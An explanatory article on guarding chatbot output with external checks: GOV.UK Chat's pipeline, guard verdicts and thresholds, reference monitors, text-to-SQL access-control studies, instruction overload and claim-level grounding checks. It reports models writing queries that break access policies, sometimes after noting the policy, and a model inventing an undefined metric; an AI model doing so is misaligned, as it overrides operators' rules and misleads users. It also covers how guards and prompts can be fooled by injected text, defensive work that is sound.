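# Blocking a Language Model's Draft from Outside: Grounding Checks, Classifiers and Refusal Logic

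## How a reply is produced and where a check can stop it

Chatbots like those that banks, shops and government departments now run have two main parts. One is a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The other is the application, the ordinary code around the model that collects the user's question, assembles the text the model will read, and displays an answer. The organisation running the application (the operator) will not want users to receive certain replies, such as a stranger's phone number or a refund policy that does not exist. It can forbid such replies in the text the model reads, and it can also have the application inspect what the model has written and hold it back if something is wrong.

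GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's question-answering service, does both, and its builders have published a good deal about how. The Government Digital Service opened it quietly to users of the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026, and reports in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) that it had handled more than 15,000 questions from about 7,800 people by the official launch in May.

### Following one question

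Suppose a user asks the service whether they would owe capital gains tax if they gave a house to their sister. The fullest public account of what happens next is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, at the time of a four-week test. Some details may have changed since then, but the outline matches later posts.

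First, pattern-matching code searches the question for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, the application rejects the question and tells the user why. This step doesn't use a model. The question about the house contains none of these, so the application sends it to a model in more than one call. In each call, the application sends the model some text, which can include instructions specific to that call, and gets text back. One call checks whether the question is a jailbreak attempt, meaning an attempt to trick the model into writing something the operator has ruled out. Another sorts questions by intent into greetings, requests for advice, and genuine questions that government guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) calls this sorting "question routing".

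The application then searches an index of GOV.UK guidance for passages close in meaning to the question. At the time of DSIT's record, the index held about 100,000 pages, cut into roughly 700,000 chunks. Engineers call this method, in which the application fetches relevant text and the model then writes from it, retrieval-augmented generation.

The application then assembles the input for the call that will produce the answer. The system prompt comes first and contains the operator's standing instructions, which here include basing answers only on GOV.UK guidance. The retrieved passages and the user's message follow. The model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks the token that marks the end.

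At this point, the model has generated a draft, but the application has not yet released it. The user sees a loading animation, which the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes as one of the details the design team worked on. While the animation plays, another model call checks the draft against a list of rules. Only a draft that passes goes to the user, with links to the pages it is based on.

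Something other than the answering model can intervene at several points. Before anyone asks a question, DSIT removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data and then builds the index, so the model never receives passages from those documents and cannot copy them out. Later checks examine the question, and then another examines the draft. An application that shows text while the model is still writing can also check the draft partway through, but GOV.UK Chat does not currently work that way.

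Checks on the input and checks on the output catch different things. An input check examines only the question, so it would pass the harmless question about the house even if the answer turns out to be wrong. It would also block a hostile question even when the model would have refused and produced a harmless draft. Input checks have an advantage in speed, because a check on a complete draft has to wait for the draft. In OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a tutorial with working code, the input check runs while the model generates its reply, so it adds little or no delay.

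### Instructions and external controls

A rule in the system prompt is a prompt-level instruction. The model receives it as text with the rest of its input and might not follow it. An external control is a check run by separate code or a separate model, and the generating model's text cannot overrule its verdict. A verdict that keeps a draft, or the rest of a draft, from reaching the user is a veto.

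An external check can use the same language model that wrote the draft. GOV.UK Chat's output check is another call to a language model, and DSIT's record lists only one such model for routing, answering and checking. The check is still external because the application acts on the verdict, and the answering call cannot skip the check or release its own draft. But the checking model reads the draft, so the draft can still mislead it. OpenAI warns in its tutorial that a language model used as a guard has the same vulnerabilities as the model it guards, and that one injected instruction may get past both. A pattern-matching rule for card numbers does not have that weakness, though it has others.

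*Output guardrails* (2024), an internal Government Digital Service decision record that is now public, explains why the team later added an output check to GOV.UK Chat. Testers who were trying to make the system misbehave had found "a number of problematic scenarios" that the team did not believe it could fix by rewording the prompt. The team considered three options: one model call per rule, which would be transparent and flexible but slow and expensive; a single call covering all the rules; and a model specially trained for the job. It chose the single call, partly to meet the deadline for a live pilot, and accepted the risk that a long combined prompt would be more likely to fail.

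Terms in this area are used inconsistently, so an auditor should not rely on them. Most of these sources call an external check a "guardrail". Singapore's GovTech uses the word for filters on the model's input and output, which can be as simple as a list of banned keywords, and distinguishes them from the safety behaviour that the developer trained into the model. PolyAI, which sells voice and chat agents, describes its platform guardrails as "prompt-level instructions to the LLM" and calls the external checks safety filters. An operator can therefore truthfully report having guardrails without having anything that can stop a draft.

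### The guard as a function

It helps to strip the external check down to its inputs and its output. A guard is any component that takes a prompt and a draft and returns a verdict:

F(prompt, draft) = 1 (block) or 0 (pass)

The application then follows a fixed rule. If F = 0, the user receives the draft. If F = 1, the user receives something else. With several guards in place, any one of them can veto, so the combined verdict is the maximum of the individual ones:

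F = max(F₁, F₂, …, Fₖ)

GOV.UK Chat's output check fits this form closely. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, part of the developer documentation, describes two kinds of reply from the checking model. "False | None" means that the draft broke no rule, so F = 0. A reply such as "True | "3, 4"" means that the draft broke rules 3 and 4, so F = 1, and the application's code converts the numbers into rule names. The rules exclude, for example, personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric.

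Checks do not all give True the same meaning. In NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for building such checks, one of the standard output checks returns True when the draft is safe, but the surrounding system expects True to mean block, so an extra line of code flips the value. A builder who gets this backwards has a guard that blocks safe drafts and passes unsafe ones. Mintlify's *Output Rails*, which documents the toolkit, also reproduces the code that reads the verdict of a content safety check. That code treats the draft as allowed if the verdict is missing, so a builder who overlooks this may have a guard that passes drafts when it breaks.

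Many guards produce a score first and a verdict second. The threshold is the score at which the guard changes from passing to blocking. If s is the score and t the threshold,

F(prompt, draft) = 1 if s(prompt, draft) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

A guard can block an acceptable draft (a false block) or pass an unacceptable one (a miss). The false-block rate is the share of acceptable drafts that it blocks, and the miss rate is the share of unacceptable drafts that it passes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts are unacceptable, and a guard blocks 18 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Its miss rate is 2/20, or 10%, and its false-block rate is 49/980, or 5%.

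OpenAI's tutorial contains a false block that the text around the code does not mention. The example assistant may talk about cats and dogs but must not recommend particular breeds. A model scores each draft from 1 (no breed advice) to 5 (several named breeds), and the application blocks any draft that scores 3 or above. A question about the best dog breeds for cat lovers produces a draft that scores 5, and the application blocks it, as intended. The last test request, for advice for a new dog owner, should pass both checks according to a comment in the code, but its draft scores 3 and the application blocks it too. Raising the threshold to 4 would release this draft and still block the first one, but it would also release any draft that scored 3 and did recommend a breed.

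### Three controls

A grounding check is a guard that tests whether given source text supports the draft's claims. For the house question, it would look for claims in the draft that the retrieved passages on capital gains tax do not support. The Government Digital Service lists groundedness first among its six criteria for evaluating the service, and DSIT reports that the team has used a model as a judge to measure it during development. None of the published descriptions mentions a step that compares each live draft with its sources and blocks it if they disagree.

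A classifier, unlike a grounding check, estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category, such as abuse, personal data or professional advice. It may not need source documents. A draft that accurately repeats a phone number from a retrieved page is grounded but can still fall into a forbidden category, and an abuse classifier may pass a draft full of invented tax thresholds. Most of GOV.UK Chat's numbered rules work by classification, with a general-purpose model as the classifier.

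Refusal logic is the set of rules that determines what the user receives after a check's verdict. In OpenAI's example, it is a single line of code that returns a fixed apology saying that the assistant cannot give breed advice. Refusal logic could also make the model try again or pass the request to a person.

Refusals cause confusion because the same words can come from the model or from the application. If the model writes "I can't answer that" because of an instruction in its system prompt to avoid the subject, the refusal is itself a draft, not an external control. The model followed the instruction this time, but it may respond differently if the question is rephrased. If the application issues the same sentence after a guard has returned 1, the refusal is an external control, and nothing the model wrote could have prevented it.

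A test by the consumer organisation Which? shows how this looks to a user. Its writer Ruby Flanagan asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt she got a different message, to the effect that the response had not met the service's content guidelines. This wording implies that there was presumably a draft, which the application withheld. The earlier replies more likely came from the routing step, which is supposed to pick out requests for advice before the service composes an answer. A user cannot tell which step produced a message, and an auditor would need the logs to find out.

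### What is known about GOV.UK Chat's error rates

Nearly 70% of users in the service's first public trial, in 2023, found its answers useful, but the team acknowledged in the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) that accuracy fell short of what the site required. Two larger pilots followed, the first on the web, where 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and the second in the app, where 641 people asked 2,670. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from an early benchmark of 76% to 90%, that the service answered 88% of the questions within its scope, and that an answer took 10.7 seconds on average. The team also counted 508 jailbreak attempts and reports that the guards stopped all of them.

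None of these figures measures the guards' false-block rate or miss rate. The 88% comes closest to a false-block rate. If a blocked draft counts as an unanswered question, false blocks affected at most 12% of in-scope questions, and probably far fewer, because the service also fails to answer when it finds no suitable guidance or cannot tell what the user meant. The 90% describes the answers but does not show what the guards did with the wrong ones. The jailbreak figure is encouraging, but the team does not explain how it identified attempts, and the total would omit any that nobody recognised. The Government Digital Service wrote in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post on jailbreaking from the start of the web pilot, that a successful attempt "remains a possibility".

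In its 2024 decision record, the team identified false positives as something to watch once the output check went live, because they would restrict what the service could do. It judged misses acceptable for the time being because the pilot was closed. That reason no longer applied once the service opened to every user of the app, and the team has not published a new one. DSIT says the team measured precision and recall, two standard accuracy measures, for the components that classify text, but gives no numbers.

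Outsiders can test only the replies that pass the checks. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the service a set of common tax questions, including the one about giving a house to a sister. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the reply was that no capital gains tax would arise. That reply had passed every check, but it is wrong as a general statement. Tax law usually treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may well be due.

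The guard failed here if its rules forbid misleading answers, as the message that Flanagan received suggests they do. If the rules cover only things like personal data and political rhetoric, the guard worked as intended and the error was outside its scope. The rules are not public. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the team released the application's code but withheld the prompts and part of the configuration, about 80 kilobytes of text, because its jailbreak testing had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage.

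## Choosing which rules to enforce outside the prompt

Knowing a system's prompts helps an attacker because the model receives the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the user's message as a single run of tokens. The model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. An instruction such as "never give out a phone number" makes some continuations less likely but doesn't set their probability to zero, and a sentence in the user's message or in a retrieved web page can make them more likely again.

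An external control's verdict binds, so a forbidden reply reaches the user only if two things go wrong:

P(forbidden reply released) = P(model writes it) × P(check misses it, given that the model wrote it)

Suppose the model breaks a rule in 2% of drafts even with the instruction, and the check misses 10% of those. Over 15,000 questions, the system would release 300 forbidden replies with the instruction alone and 30 with the check added. If code can test the rule without error, the system would release none, however often the model breaks the rule.

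### The reference monitor test

In computer security, a reference monitor is a component that allows or blocks each attempt to use a protected resource. Since the 1970s, security engineers have held it to three requirements: it must check every attempt, nobody it controls can tamper with it, and it must be small enough to verify. Most recent work that applies these requirements to language models concerns agents, models that act by calling other programs. The requirements apply equally well to a draft on its way to a user.

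**Always invoked.** The application can include the system prompt in every call, but it can't make the model apply it. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) points out that no error appears when a model drops a rule. Code between the model and the user runs every time, provided output can't reach the user any other way. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a monitor that meets this requirement by being the only connection between a model and its tools. A model-based guard in the same position also meets it, as long as a missing verdict does not count as a pass.

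A prompt is not **tamper-proof**, because untrusted text arrives in the same input and can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that this remains true "however carefully the rule is worded or the model is trained". Code in a separate process is tamper-proof, since the model cannot edit it. A model-based guard is only partly tamper-proof, because the generating model cannot change the guard's instructions but its draft can still mislead the guard.

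One reason to enforce a rule in code is that code can be short enough to check line by line, or even to prove correct. Nobody can verify a prompt by reading it, because its effect depends on billions of learned parameters in the model. A guard that is itself a model has the same problem, so a builder can only measure its error rates. *Agenra* (2026) presents an agent monitor and proves properties of its core functions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor enforces its rules however the model behaves, provided that the monitor sees every action and describes each one correctly.

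That last assumption is a problem for text. Code can provably block every string that matches a pattern for phone numbers, but it will pass a number spelled out in words. Similarly, Agenra's monitor confirms that a reviewer approved an action, but not that the reviewer was right. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back an agent's effects on the outside world but lets its replies to the user through, because harm from text is out of scope. Rule-based code therefore meets all three requirements only for rules that somebody can state exactly.

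### What enforcement changed in database tests

Database questions are good for measuring the difference because the draft is an SQL query, and code can work out which data it touches. In *GROUND*, Pillai (2026) compared four systems built on Claude Opus 4.8, first on 100 questions about an invented chain of car dealerships and then on 40 about real US vehicle-safety records. Access depended on who was asking; the manager of the West region, for example, was allowed to see only the West's figures. When that manager asked for last month's service revenue, the simplest system wrote a query that added up revenue from every region.

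| What the model received | Broke access rules, invented data | Broke access rules, real data |
|---|---|---|
| The database's structure | 78% | 33% |
| Descriptions of the relevant tables | 53% | 25% |
| Exact definitions of every metric | 35% | 33% |
| Definitions and the user's access rule, with a check on each query (GROUND) | 0% | 0% |

The third row shows that a model can have the right method for calculating a figure and still apply it to data the user isn't allowed to see. But the table overstates the effect of enforcement, because GROUND also puts the access rule in the prompt, while the other three systems were never given the rule they broke. GROUND's check sends a faulty query back to the model for up to three revisions, and only 9 of the 82 questions that called for a query needed revision for any reason. At most 11% of first drafts therefore contained an access violation that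 the check could detect, so telling the model the rule probably prevented most violations.

The zeros are also partly a result of the scoring method, because the code that rejects queries also scores them, so a violation it cannot recognise counts as compliance. Pillai acknowledges this and calls for an independent evaluator. I put more weight on a contrast between two of GROUND's rules. Besides the access rule, which is checked, the prompt tells the model to refuse requests for metrics the business has not defined, and for unlisted metrics this rule depends on the model's judgement. On 40 adversarial questions, run three times on each of four models, the access rule held every time, but Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula for an undefined metric, year-over-year change, on all three runs.

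Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, ran a cleaner test of the prompt alone. They wrote each user's access policy into the prompt and used code to check whether the model's query complied. GPT-5 broke the policy in 2.6% of cases on the easiest of three question sets, 10.5% on the next and 17.8% on the hardest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's figures were 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%, and several small open models broke it in more than half of cases. Violations were more common in queries that had to combine more tables. Some models worked out in their reasoning that the policy forbade a query and then wrote it anyway.

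Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL*, used subtler rules, such as one that lets users see an average salary but no individual salaries. With the rules in its prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote forbidden queries for 20.4% of the questions in one set and 17.8% in another. The team then enforced the rules in code on three open models, setting the probability of every forbidden column to zero wherever a model was about to write a column name. The violation rate was 0% for all three. Like an instruction, this method acts while the model writes, but it guarantees that the rules are followed. It needs access to the model's token probabilities, covers only basic SQL, and does not stop a user from piecing together a secret from several permitted queries.

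### What happens as instructions pile up

Most system prompts contain more than one rule, and a model is less likely to keep all of them as the number grows. If a model kept each rule 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would keep all of 10 rules in 0.99¹⁰ = 90% of replies and all of 80 rules in 0.99⁸⁰ = 45%. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, such as word limits, forbidden words and a fixed closing sentence, and checked every rule with code. Claude Sonnet 5 kept all the rules in 94% of replies at 10 rules, 75% at 20, 24% at 40 and none at 80.

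Each added rule seems to make the model less reliable at following the others, because that drop is steeper than independent failures would produce. If failures were independent, 94% at 10 rules would mean the model followed each rule 99.4% of the time, but 24% at 40 rules would mean only 96.5%. Even at that lower rate, about 9 of the 160 replies at 80 rules should have been perfect, and none were.

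The difficulty of the rules matters as much as their number. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) ran 369,753 code-based checks on 15 models. With eight constraints in force, models that met each constraint about 41% of the time met all eight in 5.7% of cases. Even the strongest model met the full set less than half the time once there were seven constraints. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the best of 14 models satisfied every format rule in only 48.4% of tasks, although no task had more than three such rules and a strong model had solved each task at least once.

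Evidence on long conversations is mixed. Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect of length between four and ten turns, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of 50 turns and found that average accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by 26% with one rule, by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% with rules given one after another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12%, 25% and 40% respectively. Both results could be right if models start forgetting rules only after about ten turns, though the studies also used different models and rules.

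Rules can also conflict. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* attributes much of the loss to interference between instructions, and tests a remedy in which another model call rewrites the prompt to merge duplicates and note which rule takes priority in a conflict. An operator can do the same by hand. For example, if a prompt includes both "always give a phone number for urgent cases" and "never give out phone numbers", the operator should specify which takes priority.

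These experiments mostly measure format rules, many of them in user messages, so they are a poor guide to an operator's own failure rate. Models may follow prohibitions more reliably than other rules. Kutomanov's review, *Instruction Capacity* (2026), cites work by Mittal in which a demanding second task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions but cut compliance with requirements for the end of the answer by up to half. But the review also cites AgentIF, a test on instructions from real agent applications, in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

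An auditor should ask how an operator measured compliance. In a study by Harada and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, models received ten instructions at once. A judge model rated 65.7% of the answers as meeting all ten, but when a program tested the same thing, the figure was 21.3%.

### What OWASP and the NCSC advise

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) maintains a widely used list of the ten main risks in language model applications. One entry, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises against using the system prompt as a security control. It gives the example of a bank chatbot whose prompt contains the daily transaction limit of $5,000. An attacker can learn the limit from the prompt and try to get around it, so the payment system needs to enforce it. OWASP recommends that authorization checks be deterministic and auditable and run outside the model. For other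 rules, it prefers checking the output with an independent system to relying on instructions in the prompt.

The current edition of the list, OWASP (2026), came out in August. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, it keeps the category but renames it "hidden context exposure" to cover anything in the model's input that users are not meant to see. Prompt injection, in which untrusted text acts as an instruction, is still first.

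The NCSC post is more pessimistic about fixing the model. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that someone with few privileges can trick a model into misusing its own privileges, and doubts that developers will ever fully prevent prompt injection. The post recommends safeguards that do not use a language model and that limit what the system can do. It also passes on the rule of thumb that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A support assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to customer records, whatever instructions the email contained.

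Both bodies recommend enforcing access rights outside the model. This is harder to do for a rule like "do not give investment advice", because no deterministic test for advice exists. The independent output inspector that OWASP recommends would often be another model.

### What prompts do better

The prompt is still needed. Without the access rule in its prompt, the system with exact metric definitions broke the rule on 35 of Pillai's 100 invented-data questions. A perfect check would have blocked all 35 drafts, even though many of those questions had a permitted answer. With the rule in the prompt, most first drafts passed.

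A veto can block an answer but can't supply a permitted one. Fei and Yang make this point about databases, which can reject a forbidden query but leave the user without an answer. In an extreme case, GROUND running on Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker open model, committed no access violations on the adversarial questions, but only 25% of its results were correct. An instruction in the prompt can steer the whole answer towards something permitted, such as an average when the user asked for individual salaries. It also takes little extra compute, since it adds some tokens to a call that the application makes anyway, although GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the simplest system, mostly because of its long prompt rather than its retries.

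Compliance can also improve. Developers train models to rank instructions, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools and documents. Kutomanov reports that rewarding Llama 4 Maverick for meeting every item on a list of requirements, some of them from system prompts, raised its score by 6.7 points. Operators can use simpler methods, such as repeating all the rules at the end of the input, which raised compliance by 22.3 points on average in another experiment Kutomanov describes. *One Battle After Another* (2025) found that a system prompt setting out the task helped more capable models most, although Llama 4 did slightly better without one.

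Ranking instructions still doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the higher-ranked one. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites tests in which models gave more weight to appeals to authority or expertise than to an instruction's formal rank. A well-trained model will write fewer forbidden drafts, which helps even with a check in place, because the user gets a late answer or none whenever the check catches a draft.

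### When the guard is also a prompted model

Many guards, including GOV.UK Chat's single combined check, are language models with a list of rules in their prompt, so the findings about prompts with many instructions apply to them too. A guard's task is easier than that of the model it checks, because the guard answers a narrow question and the application can reject any output other than a verdict. OpenAI reports that some of its customers' guards read only the latest message, so that a long conversation does not affect their verdicts.

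A verifier is weaker when it uses the same model as the generator. Miyamoto and colleagues had one model write a query, then judge in a second call whether the query broke the rules. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder, this cut forbidden queries from 30.7% to 13.0%, but it also cut safe, working queries from 50.1% to 28.1%. They observed that the verifier tended to miss the same violations as the generator. Such correlated errors make a second check less useful than its own error rate suggests.

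The operator's instructions to the guard greatly affect how well it works. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Uber, compared a generic model-based guard with one tailored using descriptions of what the protected assistant should and should not handle. The generic guard approved 25.0% of the cases it should have blocked, while the tailored one approved 4.7%. These figures come from Uber's own product and benchmark, but the test alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

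Code is a better tool than a model for enforcing exact rules, even when the model usually follows them. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested whether models that make quick classifications could follow an exact rule of the form "if the note contains this code word, choose this label". Models with at least 3 billion parameters followed such rules 85% to 96% of the time, but they were right in only about 30% of cases where the code word appeared inside a longer one, such as "velvet" in "velvetwood". A programmer still has to decide whether "velvetwood" counts, but the code then treats it the same way every time.

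### Where each rule belongs

A builder can sort most rules by asking two questions. The first is whether the rule concerns what the user is entitled to see. If it does, the system that holds the data should enforce it. If it doesn't, the second question is whether a programmer could write a test for the rule that never needs judgement. The examples here are for a bank's assistant.

| Kind of rule | Example | Where to enforce it | Why |
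|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | Be brief and use plain words | System prompt | It has to shape every sentence, and a lapse does little harm |
| Exact rule | No card numbers in replies | Code | The test gives the same result every time, and an auditor can read it |
| Judgement of meaning | No personal investment advice | Model-based guard | No pattern captures it, so the operator must measure the guard's errors |
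| Access right | Customers see only their own accounts | Database or document search | The model cannot disclose data that it never receives |

Rules enforced outside the prompt should usually appear in it as well, so that the model writes fewer drafts that need blocking. Access rights are the exception. For these, the prompt can describe in general terms what the assistant can help with, but it should contain no passwords, permission tables or other secrets.

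A single policy often has to be split into parts that are enforced in different places. For "never discuss another customer's account", the database should return records only for the logged-in customer. Code can block any account number in the draft that is not on that customer's list. A guard can check for drafts that describe someone else's finances without giving a number, perhaps because the user pasted in a relative's bank statement. The prompt can ask the model to explain politely that it can help only with the user's own accounts. An operator short of time should start with the database, because an error there gives the model another customer's records, and the later checks then have to catch the leak.

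## Checking a draft against its sources

Many operators want their assistant to answer only from their own documents, and GOV.UK Chat's system prompt contains such a rule. Even with such a rule and the right passage in its input, a model can still write something the passage does not support. A grounding check compares the draft with the source to find such sentences.

Amazon Web Services offers a grounding check in Bedrock, its service for running language models. Bedrock scores each draft separately for grounding and relevance, and the operator sets a minimum for each score. The documentation page *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. The draft "The capital of Japan is London" is ungrounded because it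 contradicts the source. The draft "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant because it answers a different question.

Neither score measures truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it would count as ungrounded here because AWS treats any new information that way. If the source contained the error "Kyoto is the capital of Japan," a draft that repeated it would be grounded and relevant but false. AWS and many researchers call an unsupported claim a hallucination even when it happens to be true, so a "hallucination detector" may be detecting unsupported claims rather than false ones.

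### From source text to claim scores

The builder first decides exactly which text counts as evidence. Usually this is only the passages that the application retrieved for the question. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. The answer varies between plans and changes over time, so the current policy document is better evidence than anything a model remembers from training.

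On Bedrock, the application tags the source, the question and the draft so that the check can tell them apart. But Bedrock's other filters, including the one for prompt attacks, skip any text tagged only as source. A builder who retrieves pages from outside the organisation should therefore add a second tag that makes those filters check those pages.

Next, the check splits the draft into claims. Suppose a bank's assistant works from the fee list in AWS's documentation:

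- Opening a checking account is free.
- Maintaining it costs $10 a month.
- International transfers carry a 1% charge.
- Domestic transfers are free.
- The charge for paying a credit card bill late is 23.99%.

A user asks what a checking account costs, and the model writes: "Opening a checking account is free, and keeping it costs $10 a month. Domestic transfers are free. We waive the monthly fee for students." This draft contains four claims, and the fee list supports all of them except the student waiver.

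A language model usually splits the draft into claims. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the model finds the part of each sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, adds whatever context that part needs to make sense alone, and divides the result into minimal facts. A greeting yields no claims. The splitter that Yu and colleagues use must keep negations, quantities, dates and words like "may", because losing one changes what needs checking. It isn't shown the source, because the source might influence how it words the claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) has the splitter copy the draft's wording so that it doesn't correct an error before the check.

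Splitting a draft into claims seems to be reliable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people reviewed 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. However, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) cites evidence that splitting too finely removes context. For example, "Transfers are free if they are domestic" is true for this bank, but it becomes false if the splitter shortens it to "transfers are free".

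The check then pairs each claim with passages from the source. A five-line fee list can be used whole. For a long document, a short passage makes the relevant sentence easier to find but may leave out part of the evidence. HallDetect, a system by Oukelmoun and colleagues, avoids choosing a single passage length by dividing the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces in turn and comparing each claim with all 31 pieces.

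For each pair, a model estimates whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepted the passage would have to accept the claim too. Models trained for this task, known as natural language inference, return three probabilities that add up to 1: the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. HallDetect combines them like this:

score(claim) = highest P(entailment) − highest P(contradiction)

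The check takes each maximum separately over the 31 pieces. A claim that the monthly fee is $10 might score 0.98 − 0.01 = 0.97, and a claim that it is $15 might score 0.02 − 0.95 = −0.93. The claim about a student waiver would score near zero, because no passage supports or contradicts it. A reviewer can use these scores to tell a misreading of the source from an invention. Many other checks use only the entailment probability, which runs from 0 to 1.

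### Claims that need several passages

Comparing a claim with one passage at a time fails when the evidence is scattered. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with four source sentences: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension; (2) only new users who verify their identity are eligible; (3) the trial lasts 14 days; and (4) eligible users may request one seven-day extension. A draft correctly states that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of the free trial, but confirming this requires sentences 1, 2 and 4. A check that reads two neighbouring sentences at a time would find no support for the claim and block a correct answer.

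RT4CHART, their system, makes two passes. In the first, a judge model compares each claim with overlapping windows of the source. The system provisionally labels the claim "contradicted" if any window contradicts it, or "entailed" if none does and at least one supports it. In the second pass, the judge reads the whole source and may overturn the provisional verdict, as it does for the seven-day extension. On a set of 408 responses, the second pass raised the share of faulty responses caught from 65.5% to 71.8%, with almost no change in precision. On a larger set, it also caught more faulty responses, but the extra false alarms cancelled the benefit. Windows of 25 or 35 sentences worked better than windows of 15.

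### Combining the scores

Suppose the four claims in the bank draft have entailment scores of 0.97, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.20, with the student waiver last. The threshold is 0.7, which AWS uses in its example. A higher score means stronger support from the source, so the guard blocks any draft that scores below the threshold.

| How the guard combines the scores | Result | Verdict at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
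| Mean | 0.77 | Pass |
| Geometric mean (fourth root of the product) | 0.65 | Block |
| Minimum | 0.20 | Block |

If the check uses the mean score, the bank promises students a discount that does not exist, because three sound claims offset the invented one. Adding more correct claims makes an invented one more likely to pass, an effect Oukelmoun and colleagues call dilution. The geometric mean gives low scores more weight but does not remove the problem. Nine claims at 0.96 and one at 0.20 have a geometric mean of 0.82, so the draft still passes.

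When a guard judges a draft by its lowest claim score, supported claims can't offset an unsupported one, but each extra claim raises the chance of a false block. If the scorer wrongly puts 2% of supported claims below the threshold, and these errors are independent, the guard blocks 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8% of fully supported drafts with four claims and 18% of those with ten.

A veto should normally use the minimum claim score when one wrong claim could cost the user money or do harm. An operator can apply the minimum only to claims about amounts, dates and eligibility, and be more lenient about the rest. The mean is better for tracking quality over thousands of answers or comparing two versions of a prompt, where nobody acts on a single score. The geometric mean is a reasonable way to order a queue for human review.

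Strict rules catch many unfaithful responses but also raise many false alarms. HallDetect flags a response if any claim's contradiction score matches or exceeds its support score, and otherwise uses the geometric mean. On a set of news summaries, it caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which model split the summaries into claims, but 36% to 42% of its alarms were false. The same entailment model, applied to whole summaries, caught only 52%, and 17% of its alarms were false. The two set-ups also divided the source differently, so splitting the summaries may not explain the whole difference. On summaries of dialogue, more than three quarters of HallDetect's alarms were false, which would make it unusable as a veto.

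Bedrock returns a single grounding score for the whole draft, and its documentation gives no formula. A builder can test whether length dilutes the effect of a false claim by inserting one invented claim into drafts of increasing length and comparing the scores. AWS does describe its rule for relevance, which counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. This amounts to taking the maximum across chunks, which makes sense because a response can contain some padding and still answer the question. With streamed text, though, the result may arrive after the user has read the response.

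### What produces the score

Two measures are needed to compare designs. Precision is the share of blocked drafts that deserved it, and recall is the share of bad drafts that the guard blocks, or 1 minus the miss rate. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, the guard blocked 18 of the 20 bad drafts and 49 good ones, so its recall is 90%, its precision is 18/67 = 27% and its F1 is 0.41. The same guard would have a higher F1 if bad drafts were more common, so F1 figures from different datasets are hard to compare. For comparison, a guard that blocked every draft would have a recall of 1, a precision of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of drafts that are bad.

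AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a guard gives a worse score to a randomly chosen bad draft than to a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Most recent tests use RAGTruth, a set of nearly 18,000 responses that six models from 2023 wrote from given sources. The tasks were answering questions, summarising, and turning data records into text. Human annotators marked unsupported words and found some in 35% of the 2,700 responses in the test portion.

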